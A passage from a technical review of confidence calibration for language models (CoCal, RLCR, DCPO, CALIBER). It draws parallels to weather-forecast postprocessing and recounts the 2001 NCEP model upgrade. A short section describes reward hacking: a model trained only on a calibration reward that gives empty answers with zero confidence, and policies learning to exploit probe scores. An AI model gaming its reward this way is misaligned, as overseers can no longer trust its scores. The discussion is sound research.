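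On Qwen3-8B, DCPO had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR and 0.248 for the token probabilities of a model trained with plain GRPO. Removing the separation by token lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled ECE to 0.258. Even with the separation, both kinds of update change the same weights, so training the confidence tokens can alter how the model reasons.

### A separate network with the same experience

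CoCal, the companion from *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, takes the confidence out of the policy model's weights altogether. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy model writes eight responses to each of 256 questions, and a program marks all 2,048 as right or wrong.
2. GRPO updates the policy model from those marks alone, exactly as in plain RLVR.
3. For each response, CoCal takes the final layer's hidden state at the last token and joins it to the average of that layer's hidden states over the whole response. For Qwen3-8B this gives 8,192 numbers.
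4. A small network with four hidden layers, of 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 units, turns those numbers into a confidence between 0 and 1.
5. The network adjusts its own weights to reduce the mean squared error between its confidence and the mark, coded 1 or 0.

The two updates don't have to happen together. In the experiments, the researchers saved the hidden states and marks from 120 steps, about 246,000 responses, and replayed them to the network afterwards in their original order. The replay took about 15 seconds.

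Mean squared error against a right-or-wrong mark is the Brier score, so CoCal and RLCR train confidence on the same quantity. But RLCR's model learns from the reward for each confidence it states, while CoCal's network learns directly from the error on every response. CoCal therefore shouldn't be affected by the lack of practice that Wang and colleagues describe. On one set of competition problems, more than 99% of RLCR's confidences fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, while CoCal's were much more spread out.

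Another version of CoCal uses the group's success rate as the target for right responses and 0 for wrong ones. This lowers confidence. For example, on a question the model gets right half the time, the average target is 25%.

The comparison on Qwen3-8B covers five sets of maths problems, with equal weight for each set:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RLVR, model states its confidence | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 |
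| Plain RLVR, agreement among ten answers | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 |
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 |
| PostCal, separate network trained afterwards | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.872 |
| CoCal, right-or-wrong targets | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |

CoCal had the lowest ECE, slightly below RLCR's. RLCR was 9.9 points less accurate, and DCPO was 5.0 points less accurate. Agreement among ten answers ranked the responses slightly better than CoCal did, but it requires ten generations per question, while CoCal requires one, plus about 0.2 milliseconds to run its network.

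PostCal is the most useful comparison for anyone working with a model that has already been trained. It uses the same network, the same kind of targets and the same number of responses as CoCal, but all of its responses are new ones from the finished model. Its ECE was only 0.024 higher than CoCal's, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on using responses from during the model's training. CoCal may have done better because the policy model made mistakes early in training, which gave the network more wrong answers to learn from. The order of the data could also have contributed, since CoCal's was chronological and PostCal's was shuffled.

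PostCal's result also casts doubt on Ma and colleagues' conclusion that RLVR distorts a model's internal representations too much for later correction to work well. They inferred this from a separate classifier tested on a GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B, which got an AUROC of only 0.575 across five maths sets. However, that classifier used token probabilities rather than hidden states. PostCal reached 0.872 using the hidden states of a similarly trained model.

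### From mathematics to factual questions

The CoCal paper then tested the same models on five sets of factual questions without further training. Both the policy models and the separate networks had been trained only on mathematics. With the group-based targets, CoCal's average ECE was 0.104, compared with 0.176 for PostCal, 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO. Its AUROC was 0.725, and the other three methods scored between 0.62 and 0.67.

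The models got only about 31% of these questions right, which favours any method that tends towards low confidence. On WebQuestions, the one set where the policy model got more than half right, CoCal was underconfident, with an average confidence of 44% against an accuracy of 57%. Still, it ranked answers better than RLCR and DCPO did, and general caution wouldn't improve the ranking.

Damani and colleagues had found the opposite. They fine-tuned a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers of their plain RLVR model. On HotpotQA, the second model did nearly as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07, and on maths its AUROC was higher than that of basic RLCR (0.78 against 0.67). But the RLCR model was better on unfamiliar question sets. After training on HotpotQA, its AUROC on those sets was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the separate judge and 0.53 for a linear probe on hidden states.

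The two experiments used different policy models, training questions and test questions, and their separate modules took different inputs. CoCal's network is also more flexible than a linear probe. Any of these differences could explain why the results disagree. In each experiment, the method that generalised best was also the one the researchers had designed themselves. We don't yet know whether confidence generalises better to new subjects when it is trained inside the model or in a separate module.

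### Whether joint training costs accuracy

The 9.9-point loss is the strongest argument against training confidence inside the model, so we should compare it with results from other experiments. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), from Cohere's research lab, has the model state its confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. Only the question is available before reasoning, so the target for the first confidence is the share of the model's responses to that question that are right. After answering, the target is whether that particular answer is right. The reward combines a Brier term for each stated confidence with the usual reward for correctness and a reward for following the format.

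They trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems with numerical answers. CALIBER's accuracy on problems of the same kind was 0.9 points below plain RLVR for the smaller model and 1.6 points below for the larger, while ECE fell from 0.211 to 0.028 and from 0.162 to 0.022. (These ECE figures are somewhat flattering, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which checkpoint to report.) They also trained both models with RLCR's reward, and Wang and colleagues ran RLCR and DCPO again on Qwen3-8B. With those results added, the record looks like this:

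| Experiment | Test and model | Plain RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* | Five maths sets, Qwen3-8B | 63.8% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Five maths sets, Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight maths sets, Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 62.1% | not tested |
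| Damani and colleagues | Three maths sets, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | not tested |
| Finlay and colleagues | Numerical maths, 30B model | 83.3% | 82.6% | not tested |
| Finlay and colleagues | GPQA, 30B model | 59.9% | 42.8% | not tested |

On most of these tests, the loss is about one point or less. Wang and colleagues found no loss with the same policy model that lost 9.9 points in the CoCal comparison.

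Part of the larger figure comes from how the test sets were weighted. Four of the five have 30 to 45 problems, but each counts as much as the fifth, which has 500. RLCR was only 0.4 points behind on the 500-problem set but 22 points behind on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, which alone accounts for nearly half of the average loss. CoCal's figures are averages over five random seeds for the small network, so they don't measure how much a policy model's accuracy varies between training runs. With the larger Qwen3-14B, RLCR's deficit on AIME 2024 shrank from 15 points to 2.

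Another part of the accuracy loss seems to come from asking for a confidence figure at all. The plain RLVR model's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 60.2% when it was instructed to report its confidence along with the answer. Ma and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 60.4% to 57.4%. Compared with a plain model that also has to report its confidence, DCPO loses 1.4 points instead of 5.0 in the CoCal comparison, and RLCR loses 6.3. A separate network avoids this loss too, which is a real advantage of separation but isn't evidence that the two training goals interfere with each other.

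The result on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is harder to dismiss. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLCR's reward lost 17 points on GPQA but less than a point on maths. The loss on GPQA was only 1.9 points under CALIBER, and the 7-billion-parameter model lost nothing under RLCR. Finlay and colleagues don't explain the 17-point drop.

A problem in one of Damani and colleagues' models may give a clue. The model had a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR on maths, and its accuracy on other subjects was 8.7 points lower than with plain RLVR. They found from its responses that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this recovered 6 of the 8.7 points.

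Joint training therefore usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but it can occasionally reduce it a lot in areas the developer may not be checking. Anyone who uses it has to retest the policy model's answers on everything that matters. A separate network doesn't change those answers, so adding one doesn't require retesting them.

### What comes with the weights

Joint training builds the ability to estimate confidence into the model's weights, so anyone who copies or hosts the model gets it without installing a second component. Users who see only the model's text can also benefit, whereas a CoCal network requires access to the hidden states.

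Expressing confidence in the model's own words also has some value, and CoCal leaves those words unchanged. In the five-set comparison, the plain RLVR model's stated confidence averaged 97% when asked, while the companion's average for the same model was 64%. Users would see contradictory confidence levels if a product showed both, and would be misled if it showed only the model's text. RLCR's written analysis also describes what is in doubt, and another module can use it. When Damani and colleagues trained small classifiers to judge answers, those given responses containing such an analysis were better calibrated than those given plain RLVR responses, but the difference disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter classifier.

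Both approaches can produce a confidence estimate before the answer. CALIBER's model generates the estimate itself, while a version of CoCal's separate network can compute one from the hidden state at the end of the question. On maths, CoCal's early estimate had an AUROC of 0.785, compared with 0.884 for the group-target version that uses the finished response. But the early estimate was ready within 25 to 44 milliseconds, soon enough to send the question to a stronger model instead.

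Confidence training inside the model travels with the weights, but this advantage is limited when the model changes. A replacement from another developer comes with whatever confidence training that developer gave it. Further RLVR on the same model without a calibration term may well bring back overconfidence, which plain RLVR tends to produce. Restoring calibrated statements then requires training the policy model again and retesting its answers. A separate network also has to work with the new model's hidden states, and experiments are needed to determine how well CoCal's network works with changed policies, but retraining it can't make the model's answers worse. The two approaches are also easy to combine, because a stated confidence from RLCR is a number between 0 and 1 that temperature or Platt scaling can correct like any other.

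### Training against the layer's score

Training the confidence layer separately keeps that training from changing the policy model's answers. It also keeps the policy model from learning to inflate the confidence score, as long as nobody uses the score as a reward. That use is tempting because the layer could supply a reward for questions that no program can check. But the policy model would then learn to produce whatever the layer scores highly, which could include wrong answers.

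Damani and colleagues trained their plain RLVR model further with only the Brier term, leaving out the reward for correct answers. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero, which made its calibration perfect but reduced its accuracy to zero. When they applied the same reward only to the analysis and the confidence figure, so that it couldn't change the answers, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

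In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT against probes, with precautions, to make it state fewer false facts. A stronger model with web search labelled examples, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's hidden states. They then used the probes to reward Gemma for withdrawing or correcting doubtful claims, at about one-ninetieth of the cost of using the stronger model each time.

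During training, the probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. This meant the new model had to change its text to raise its score, and couldn't just change its own hidden states while writing the same falsehoods. The researchers also kept the probes simple, because a more flexible reward model can fit the marked examples in many ways, some of which a policy model can exploit. The whole system reduced false claims by 58%, but 48 of those points came from the corrections and their effect on the text that followed, and only 10 from the model making fewer false claims in the first place.

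With a frozen copy, a model can still find false wording that the probes score highly. RLCR is safer in this respect because its reward compares every stated confidence with a checked answer. Once a layer's own score is the reward, a rising score is no longer evidence of rising accuracy, so the developer needs to check the score against newly marked answers kept out of the training.

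## Why a correction fitted to one model fails on the next

In the simplest weather correction, the formulas for the coefficients contain the old model's average and spread, so a reader can work out the effect of replacing that model.

### The old model's numbers in the formula

Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2020), in *Correcting for model changes in statistical postprocessing*, use a correction with a single predictor, the model's own forecast of the quantity in question:

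corrected forecast = a + b × (model forecast)

The model's forecasts contain errors and so do the observations. To allow for both, the method chooses a and b to minimise the squared error divided by sd(truth)² + b² × sd(model)², where sd is the standard deviation. The minimum is at

b = sd(truth) / sd(model)

a = mean(truth) − b × mean(model)

Ordinary least squares, the method behind MOS, has the same formula for a but multiplies b by the correlation between forecasts and truth, which can also change with the model. At long range that correlation is close to zero, so least squares gives nearly the same forecast every day. *Post-processing through linear regression* advises against using least squares at long range.

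With these values of a and b, the corrected forecasts have the same mean and standard deviation as the truth. If a new model has a different mean or standard deviation and the old a and b stay in place, the result is

mean of corrected forecasts = mean(truth) + b × (new model's mean − old model's mean)

sd of corrected forecasts = sd(truth) × (new model's sd / old model's sd)

Both errors depend on how much the model has changed, and it makes no difference whether the change was an improvement. Suppose afternoon temperatures at a station average 15 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the old model's forecasts average 13 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C. Then b = 5/4 = 1.25 and a = 15 − 1.25 × 13 = −1.25. The new model gets both numbers right:

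| Temperatures (°C) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 15 | 5 |
| Old model | 13 | 4 |
| Old model, corrected | 15 | 5 |
| New model | 15 | 5 |
| New model, old correction | 17.5 | 6.25 |

Even if the new model were exactly right every day, the old correction would add an error of −1.25 + 0.25 × temperature. The error would be zero on a 5 °C day but 5 °C on a 25 °C day, making the forecast 30 °C. The typical (root-mean-square) error would be 2.8 °C.

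A fitted temperature for a language model fails in the same way, since dividing the log-odds by T is the same as multiplying them by a slope of 1/T. In the earlier example, the old model's 95% answers were right 75% of the time, which gave T = 2.68. If the new model's 95% answers are right 95% of the time, the layer still turns 95% into 75%. The error is 20 points, the same size as the old model's error before correction, but the confidence is now too low instead of too high. A company that sends every answer below 80% to a human reviewer would send all of these, although only one in twenty is wrong.

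Users can't look up whether a new model needs the old correction. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the release reports of the major frontier models and found that GPT-4's was the last to include calibration curves. The later reports it covers, up to those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, give no calibration metrics.

### Three things that can change

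A corrected probability stays accurate as long as answers with a given score are correct as often as they were in the data used to fit the correction. Three kinds of change can alter how often they are correct, and each requires a different fix.

A correction can fail on a new model because the mix of questions has changed. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every answer, and is right on 90% of history questions and 60% of maths questions. With equal numbers of each, the correction should lower 95% to 75%. If a new release attracts users who ask four maths questions for every history question, it should lower 95% to 66%, even if the new model performs just as the old one did on both subjects.

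An old correction may still help after a change of this kind. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a correction to a model's scores on ordinary text and applied it to the same items in capital letters. The average ECE on the capitals was 0.260 with no correction, 0.169 with the old correction and 0.116 with a new one, so the old correction gave 63% of the improvement that the new one did. The model's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, so it had probably also become less reliable at a given score.

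When only the mix of questions has changed, the developer can refit the correction on the old marked answers, giving more weight to the kinds of question that have become more common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that this works if the weights are exact and the old data include every kind of question in the new mix. They studied language models that judge whether another model's answer is right, and they changed the task rather than the judge, but the proof covers any change of mix. In an artificial test designed to need reweighting, reweighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. On real tasks, such as moving from maths to summarisation, it brought no improvement. The old and new questions had so little wording in common that a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, so there were no suitable old examples to weight more heavily.

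The second kind of change is in how often the model is right at a given score, on the same questions. This change caused the failure in the T = 2.68 example, and no amount of unmarked data can reveal it. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a case in which every answer has the same score, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are right. The questions and scores are identical in both versions, so a procedure that uses no marked answers must give the same probability in both. That probability will be at least 25 points off in one of them.

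Knowing the new model's overall accuracy isn't enough either. A calibrated model that gives half its answers a score of 25% and the other half 75% has an accuracy of 50%. A new model with the same scores that was right on 75% of the low-scoring answers and 25% of the high-scoring ones would also have an accuracy of 50%, but every score would be 50 points off. Real upgrades are unlikely to reverse the pattern like this, but the example shows why a developer needs marked answers across the range of scores.

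Finally, the meaning of the signal can change. Clinical risk models have this problem when hospitals change how they measure a predictor. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real examples in which such a change made a risk model miscalibrated. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a more careful measurement can do this as easily as a careless one, because the model's coefficients were fitted to the old way of measuring.

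Further training of the policy model can cause a correction layer that reads its hidden states to fail. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps. The researchers then ran both versions of the model on the same inputs and fitted a linear map (with an offset) from the new hidden states to the old ones. This restored the probes in all nine cases without using any marked answers. Rotating the new states recovered only about half of the loss, so the further training had also stretched or skewed them.

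Probes don't always fail like this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fitted probes for harmful prompts on base models and applied them to successors fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. The probes carried over. This is possible partly because a linear probe measures hidden states along one direction and loses little signal if the relevant direction turns slightly. After a 30° turn, the probe still picks up 87% of the signal (the cosine of 30°), though at 90° it picks up none.

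Realigning the hidden states fixes only the correction layer's input. The new model may be right more often than the old one at the same probe reading, so the developer still needs answers marked for correctness to check the probabilities.

### Why ranking tests miss the fault

If S₊ and S₋ are the scores of a random right answer and a random wrong one, then

AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋).

If a correction g always gives a higher output for a higher input, then g(S₊) is greater than g(S₋) exactly when S₊ is greater than S₋, and the two outputs are equal exactly when the scores are equal. Both terms therefore stay the same, and so does AUROC. This holds for the new model's answers even if g was fitted to the old model.

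AUROC measures only how well the new model's scores rank its answers, so a developer who checks an upgrade by AUROC cannot tell whether the correction still fits. Suppose the new model is right on 95% of the answers to which it assigns 95% confidence. A temperature of T = 1 leaves that confidence at the correct 95%, T = 2.68 lowers it to 75%, and T = 27 lowers it to 53%, yet the AUROC is identical for all three. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC because it often gives neighbouring scores the same output, which creates ties.

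EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after a heart operation, is a well-documented case. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk was 7.6% and only 2.8% died. AUROC, which measures how well the formula ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend, so checking it alone would not have revealed the growing error in the predicted risks.

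The error matters when someone uses the probability to make a decision. In one test, Afrin and Shihab accepted an answer if its confidence was at least 50%. A Platt correction fitted on other tasks cut the share accepted from 74% to 37%.

Comparing average confidence with accuracy finds errors of this kind, because the calibration error is at least as large as the gap between the two. In the T = 2.68 example, the layer's average confidence is 75% and the new model's accuracy is 95%, so the calibration error is at least 0.20. The comparison can miss errors that cancel out, such as when low scores are too low and high scores are too high.

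### Calculating the new coefficients from the model change

A weather service that changes its model usually knows exactly what it changed. Demaeyer and Vannitsem propose using this knowledge to calculate new values of a and b without making any forecasts with the new model. The only new quantities in the formulas are the mean and standard deviation of the new model's forecasts. Response theory, a branch of physics, offers a way to estimate how such averages change after a small disturbance.

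Write the old model as dy/dt = F(y), where y is the state of the simulated atmosphere and F gives its rate of change. The new model is dy/dt = F(y) + Ψ(y), where Ψ is the modification, such as a slightly different friction term. Both start from the same observed state. To a first approximation, the difference between their forecasts, δy, follows

d(δy)/dt = F′(y) δy + Ψ(y), with δy = 0 at the start.

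F′(y) measures how sensitive the old model is to small differences in its current state. Weather centres call the equation without Ψ the tangent linear model, and some centres already have one for other purposes. The developer calculates δy along many of the old model's forecasts. The average of δy is the change in the mean, and the average of 2yδy is approximately the change in the mean square. These two averages are enough to find the new a and b.

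The approximation ignores terms that depend on the square of the change, so the change has to be small. In the temperature example, the old model's mean square is 4² + 13² = 185. The new model raises the mean by 2 and the standard deviation by 1, so the first-order estimate of its mean square is 185 + (2 × 13 × 2) + (2 × 4 × 1) = 245. The true value is 5² + 15² = 250. Subtracting the square of the new mean, 225, from the estimate gives a variance of 20 instead of 25, which makes b 1.12 instead of 1. If the model had changed by only a tenth as much, the error in the variance would have been 0.05 instead of 5.

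Even with the full change, the estimate is much better than the old correction. It gives corrected forecasts a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 5.6 °C, while the old correction gives 17.5 °C and 6.25 °C. Demaeyer and Vannitsem also solved a simple random process of this kind by hand and found that adding the second-order terms made the result exact.

Their more realistic test used a simplified atmosphere with two layers, a mountain and a valley, and 20 variables. One version served as reality. The old forecast model was a copy with slightly wrong friction or cooling, and the new model had a smaller error in the same setting. The change was small, but they report that the old correction "completely fails" on the new model's forecasts. For forecasts up to about four days ahead, the calculated coefficients did almost as well as ones fitted to the new model.

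After that they became much worse. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences grow quickly, and at longer ranges a few forecasts produced very large values of δy that dominated the average. The number of forecasts needed for a stable average then grows exponentially with the range. This limit did no harm in this experiment, because even a properly fitted correction stopped helping after about four days.

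The more serious difficulty is the amount of computation. Twenty runs of the tangent model gave good coefficients up to two days ahead, but so did twenty ordinary forecasts with the new model, and Demaeyer and Vannitsem concede that their method "cannot really compete" with those forecasts in this setting. The method also requires a tangent model and a formula for Ψ, which is easy to write down for a changed friction coefficient but may not be for a rewritten cloud scheme. And a small change in a setting doesn't always change the correction proportionally; *Bias correction and post-processing under climate change* (Vannitsem, 2011) found that this depended on the system.

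### Whether this could work for retrained networks

Further training changes a language model's weights, and a developer who has both versions knows exactly how. If the change is small, a first-order calculation can predict its effect on the model's outputs. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tested this by changing the weights of one layer in a version of Qwen3-4B. The calculation predicted the change in a chosen token's logit well for small and moderate updates but was inaccurate for very large ones. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can be from its linear approximation, but also cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning did not behave linearly.

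However, anyone who has the new weights can run the new model on a few hundred marked questions. A prediction would be more useful before training, when there is no new model to run.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) comes closest to that. It calculates how a trained model's loss on a test example would change if each training example counted slightly more or less. To test these predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, retrained the model, and compared the results. The correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The method can handle measurements other than loss, so in principle a developer could use it to predict a model's calibration. But it assumes that everything else about the training stays the same, including the starting weights and the order of the data. It also requires a training procedure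 in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, which many standard procedures lack.

Other work uses response theory directly. *Structural Inference* (2025) defines a network's susceptibility as the rate at which a measured property changes in response to a small shift in the training data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) use the idea in reverse. They choose a change in behaviour and calculate how much weight each training example should have to produce it. They applied this method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. The model was biased towards long, heavily formatted responses. After they retrained it on the reweighted data, its accuracy rose from 42% to 57% on comparisons where the worse response had the more elaborate style.

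That change was far too large for the first-order theory to be accurate, and the researchers use the theory only as a guide to the change's direction. As a side effect, accuracy fell by 44 points on safe requests that the model should prefer to see answered, in cases where the better response was also the more elaborate one. The calculation took about 2,000 hours of processing on Nvidia B200 chips, not counting the retraining. The same weights worked well on smaller and larger models from the same family, with gains of 16 and 14 points, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.

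None of these works calculates a new temperature or new regression coefficients, and all of them start from a modified version of a known model or its training data. When a provider replaces one commercial model with another, the customer has neither model's weights nor a description of the change from which to calculate a new correction.

### If the next model needs no correction

This would matter less if models were becoming too good to be worth correcting. In *Are Model Output Statistics Still Needed?*, Neilley and Hanson raised this possibility for weather models. They argued that as models improve, random error shrinks more slowly than systematic error because much of it comes from other sources, such as the observations. The remaining systematic errors then become harder to detect. A longer archive would help, but only if the model stayed the same while the archive grew.

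They tested forecasts from the American GFS model for 80 US cities in the first half of 2003. The first 100 days supplied the training data and about 50 later days the test. To find out which part of the correction was useful, they first removed the model's average error and then added a regression to predict what remained:

| Typical error | Uncorrected | Average error removed | Regression added | Ordinary regression |
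|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 1–8 days ahead (°C) | 2.96 | 2.76 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| Temperature, 2 days ahead (°C) | 2.44 | 2.34 | 2.54 | 2.28 |
| Chance of rain, 1–8 days ahead | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 | not available |
| Wind speed, 1–8 days ahead (m/s) | 2.14 | 2.24 | 1.93 | not available |

The "regression added" column uses every regression that explained at least 10% of the variation in the training data. These regressions clearly improved only the wind forecasts. They made the temperature and rain forecasts worse, and stricter selection helped there mainly by leaving most of them out.

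These results are weak evidence that GFS had little left to correct. A hundred days is a short archive for choosing among about 35 predictors, and those days ran from January into April, so equations fitted mostly to winter were tested on spring and early summer. The regression raised the temperature error from 2.76 to 3.99 °C, which suggests that it had fitted patterns that did not last. If the errors had been too random to correct, a careful regression would have left the forecasts about as they were. Neilley and Hanson also point to the short archive, and they expected that adding climate averages as predictors would have improved the regressions considerably. In addition, the "uncorrected" temperatures had already been adjusted for the station's height, and the "uncorrected" chance of rain came from a formula based on humidity and rainfall.

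*Trends in the predictive performance of raw ensemble weather forecasts* found the opposite over a longer period. It compared corrected and uncorrected forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) between January 2002 and March 2014. The benefit of correction stayed almost constant for temperature, rain and wind, although the researchers had expected it to shrink as the model improved.

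AI weather models also need correction. ECMWF now runs one beside its physics-based model, and *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) reports that both often have systematic errors. When Australia's Bureau of Meteorology put ECMWF's AI forecasts through its existing correction system, accuracy improved about as much as it did for traditional forecasts, according to *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (2025). The Bureau didn't have to change the system's configuration or workflow, so a correction procedure can work on a different kind of model from the one it was built for, even though its fitted coefficients may not.

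Some language models may need no correction on some questions, as Fable 5 apparently didn't on the finance and insurance questions described earlier. That is a reason to remove or refit the old layer, because the right correction for a calibrated model is T = 1 and any other value makes its calibration worse. Afrin and Shihab saw signs of this among their judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best uncorrected Brier score, 0.232, and Platt corrections borrowed from other tasks made it worse by 0.052 on average. Corrections fitted to 16 marked answers from the new task improved it by the same amount. This was only one model, with 24 test answers per task, but it suggests that a borrowed correction can harm a fairly strong model that would still benefit from its own.

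## Testing an old correction on a new weather model before the switch

Calculating how an old correction will go wrong requires knowing how the new model's forecasts differ from the old model's, which is usually unknown until the new model has been running for a while. Weather services therefore try the old correction on the new model before they retire the old model. In the United States, two offices of the National Weather Service share this work. The National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) run the forecast models, and the Meteorological Development Laboratory (MDL) fits and maintains the MOS equations that correct the models' forecasts.

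### How the test works

1. NCEP runs the new model alongside the old one, which continues to supply the official forecasts.
2. MDL applies the existing MOS equations to the new model's output, with every coefficient unchanged.
3. MDL compares both sets of MOS forecasts with the same observations, at the same stations and on the same days.
4. It scores each weather element and each forecast range separately.

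Temperature forecasts get two scores, the mean absolute error (the average size of the miss) and the bias (the average of forecast minus observation). If one forecast is 3°F too warm and another is 1°F too cold, the mean absolute error is 2°F and the bias is +1°F. Rain probabilities get a Brier score. Both sets of forecasts cover the same weather, so a difficult month raises the errors in both, and the gap between them mostly reflects the change of model.

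In April 1990 NCEP's predecessor ran a four-week test of this kind on a package of changes to a regional model. The effect on MOS was a major concern because there were no plans to refit its equations. The National Weather Service's *NMC Models Update* (1990) reports minor differences but no significant loss of quality.

The new model should not change during the test. NCEP's *model changes* (2001) explains that NCEP found several small coding errors while testing its 2001 upgrade of the global model, but left them in until after the switch so that the long test would remain clean. One error in the same upgrade was too serious to leave, and MDL's test of the old equations led to its discovery.

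### The 2001 upgrade of the global model

In May 2000, MDL introduced new MOS equations for the global model, covering more than 1,000 sites. *The New AVN/MRF MOS Development and Model Changes*, by Erickson, Dallavalle and Carroll, describes the precautions MDL took because it expected the model to keep changing. MDL stored the model's output on a standard grid that would stay the same if the model's resolution changed. It smoothed the predictors and added each station's long-run weather frequencies, which don't depend on the model. However, it kept some predictors that it knew were sensitive to model changes, such as the model's temperature two metres above the ground, because they were closely related to the observed weather.

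Less than a year later, NCEP was ready to change how the model represented clouds and the mixing of winds by tropical convection. The model had been forecasting tropical storms that never formed, and the new version produced far fewer of them. *MRF changes* (2001), a notice NCEP sent to users on 26 February, listed this and other improvements after what it called extensive internal evaluation, but didn't mention any change in temperatures near the ground.

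MDL began receiving the new model's forecasts in March and tested the old equations on them at about 330 sites. The equations still worked well for rain probability and sky cover. But at most forecast ranges, their maximum and minimum temperatures were about 2°F colder than the official MOS forecasts for the same days, and less accurate. MDL reported this to the modellers, who found an error in the calculation of snow albedo, the share of sunlight that snow reflects, and corrected it on 14 April.

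After the correction, the March comparison no longer applied to the model NCEP was going to use. NCEP therefore reran February with the new model to get a month of winter forecasts, and MDL also tested the corrected version as it ran from mid-April to mid-May.

| Test | Effect on temperature bias | Effect on temperature accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| March, before the snow correction | About 2°F colder | Worse |
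| February, rerun | From about 1°F too warm to 0.5°F too cold | Slightly better overall, worse in Alaska beyond five days |
| 14 April to 15 May | Colder again | Daytime maximum worse, night-time minimum nearly unchanged |

The February forecasts had shifted by about 1.5°F, most of the shift seen in March, even though the February result looks reassuring. The old forecasts were too warm that month, so cooling them made them more accurate. In spring, further cooling made the daytime forecasts less accurate. MDL's *Impact of May 15, 2001 changes to the AVN/MRF model* (2001) estimates that the error of the daytime maximum increased by up to 0.5°F on average, based on the first two weeks after the correction. A developer who had seen only the February accuracy scores would have missed the change in bias.

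MDL wrote that "our samples were small" and was reluctant to say whether its forecasts would become more or less accurate. It warned users to expect slightly cooler temperatures, especially in the warmer part of the day, and slightly drier dewpoints (the dewpoint, a measure of moisture, is the temperature at which air would become saturated). Rain probabilities also seemed slightly worse in spring, but the period had been short and dry.

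By 11 May NCEP had acknowledged the problem too, telling users in its final notice that a long-standing warm bias near the surface in the West had become a cool one and that it was working on a further correction. The upgrade still went live on 16 May because NCEP and its advisers judged that removing the false tropical storms mattered more than the cool bias.

It's hard to say how well that decision turned out. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2002), in *NCEP Global Model Tropical Forecast Upgrades*, report a dramatic improvement in forecasts of storm tracks during the 2001 hurricane season, but they credit several years of upgrades, including changes to the data and to the way the model represented storms at the start of a forecast. Even a perfect measurement of the damage to MOS wouldn't have shown whether the decision was right, because there is no common scale for comparing that damage with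 false hurricanes.

### Whether recent training data would have been safer

After the switch, Erickson and colleagues asked whether the equations had suffered because of what MDL had trained them on. The warm-season temperature equations came from forecasts made between 1992 and 1999 by several versions of the model. That mixture could have blurred the relationships that MOS depends on. So they fitted two new sets of equations to more recent data and compared all the versions on the weather of 14 April to 15 May 2001:

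| Equations fitted to | Model they were applied to | Accuracy of temperature forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | Old | Best |
| 1992–1999 | New | Second |
| 1997–2000 | New | Almost as good as second |
| 1999–2000 | New | Worst |

The last set did worst, even though it had the most consistent training data because it left out everything before a major change to the model in 1998. Erickson and colleagues conclude that a long sample covering many kinds of weather and several model versions gives the most robust equations.

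That is a reasonable reading, but the 1999–2000 sample was both the shortest and the most closely fitted to one version of the model. Either could have hurt its results, and the experiment can't separate the two. None of the samples contained forecasts from the new model, so the ranking shows only which old data work best after a change, not whether old data are better than new data once the new model has produced some. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, a 2024 study, did include forecasts from the later model versions and also found that longer training periods gave better results.

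### Correcting the predictors instead of the equations

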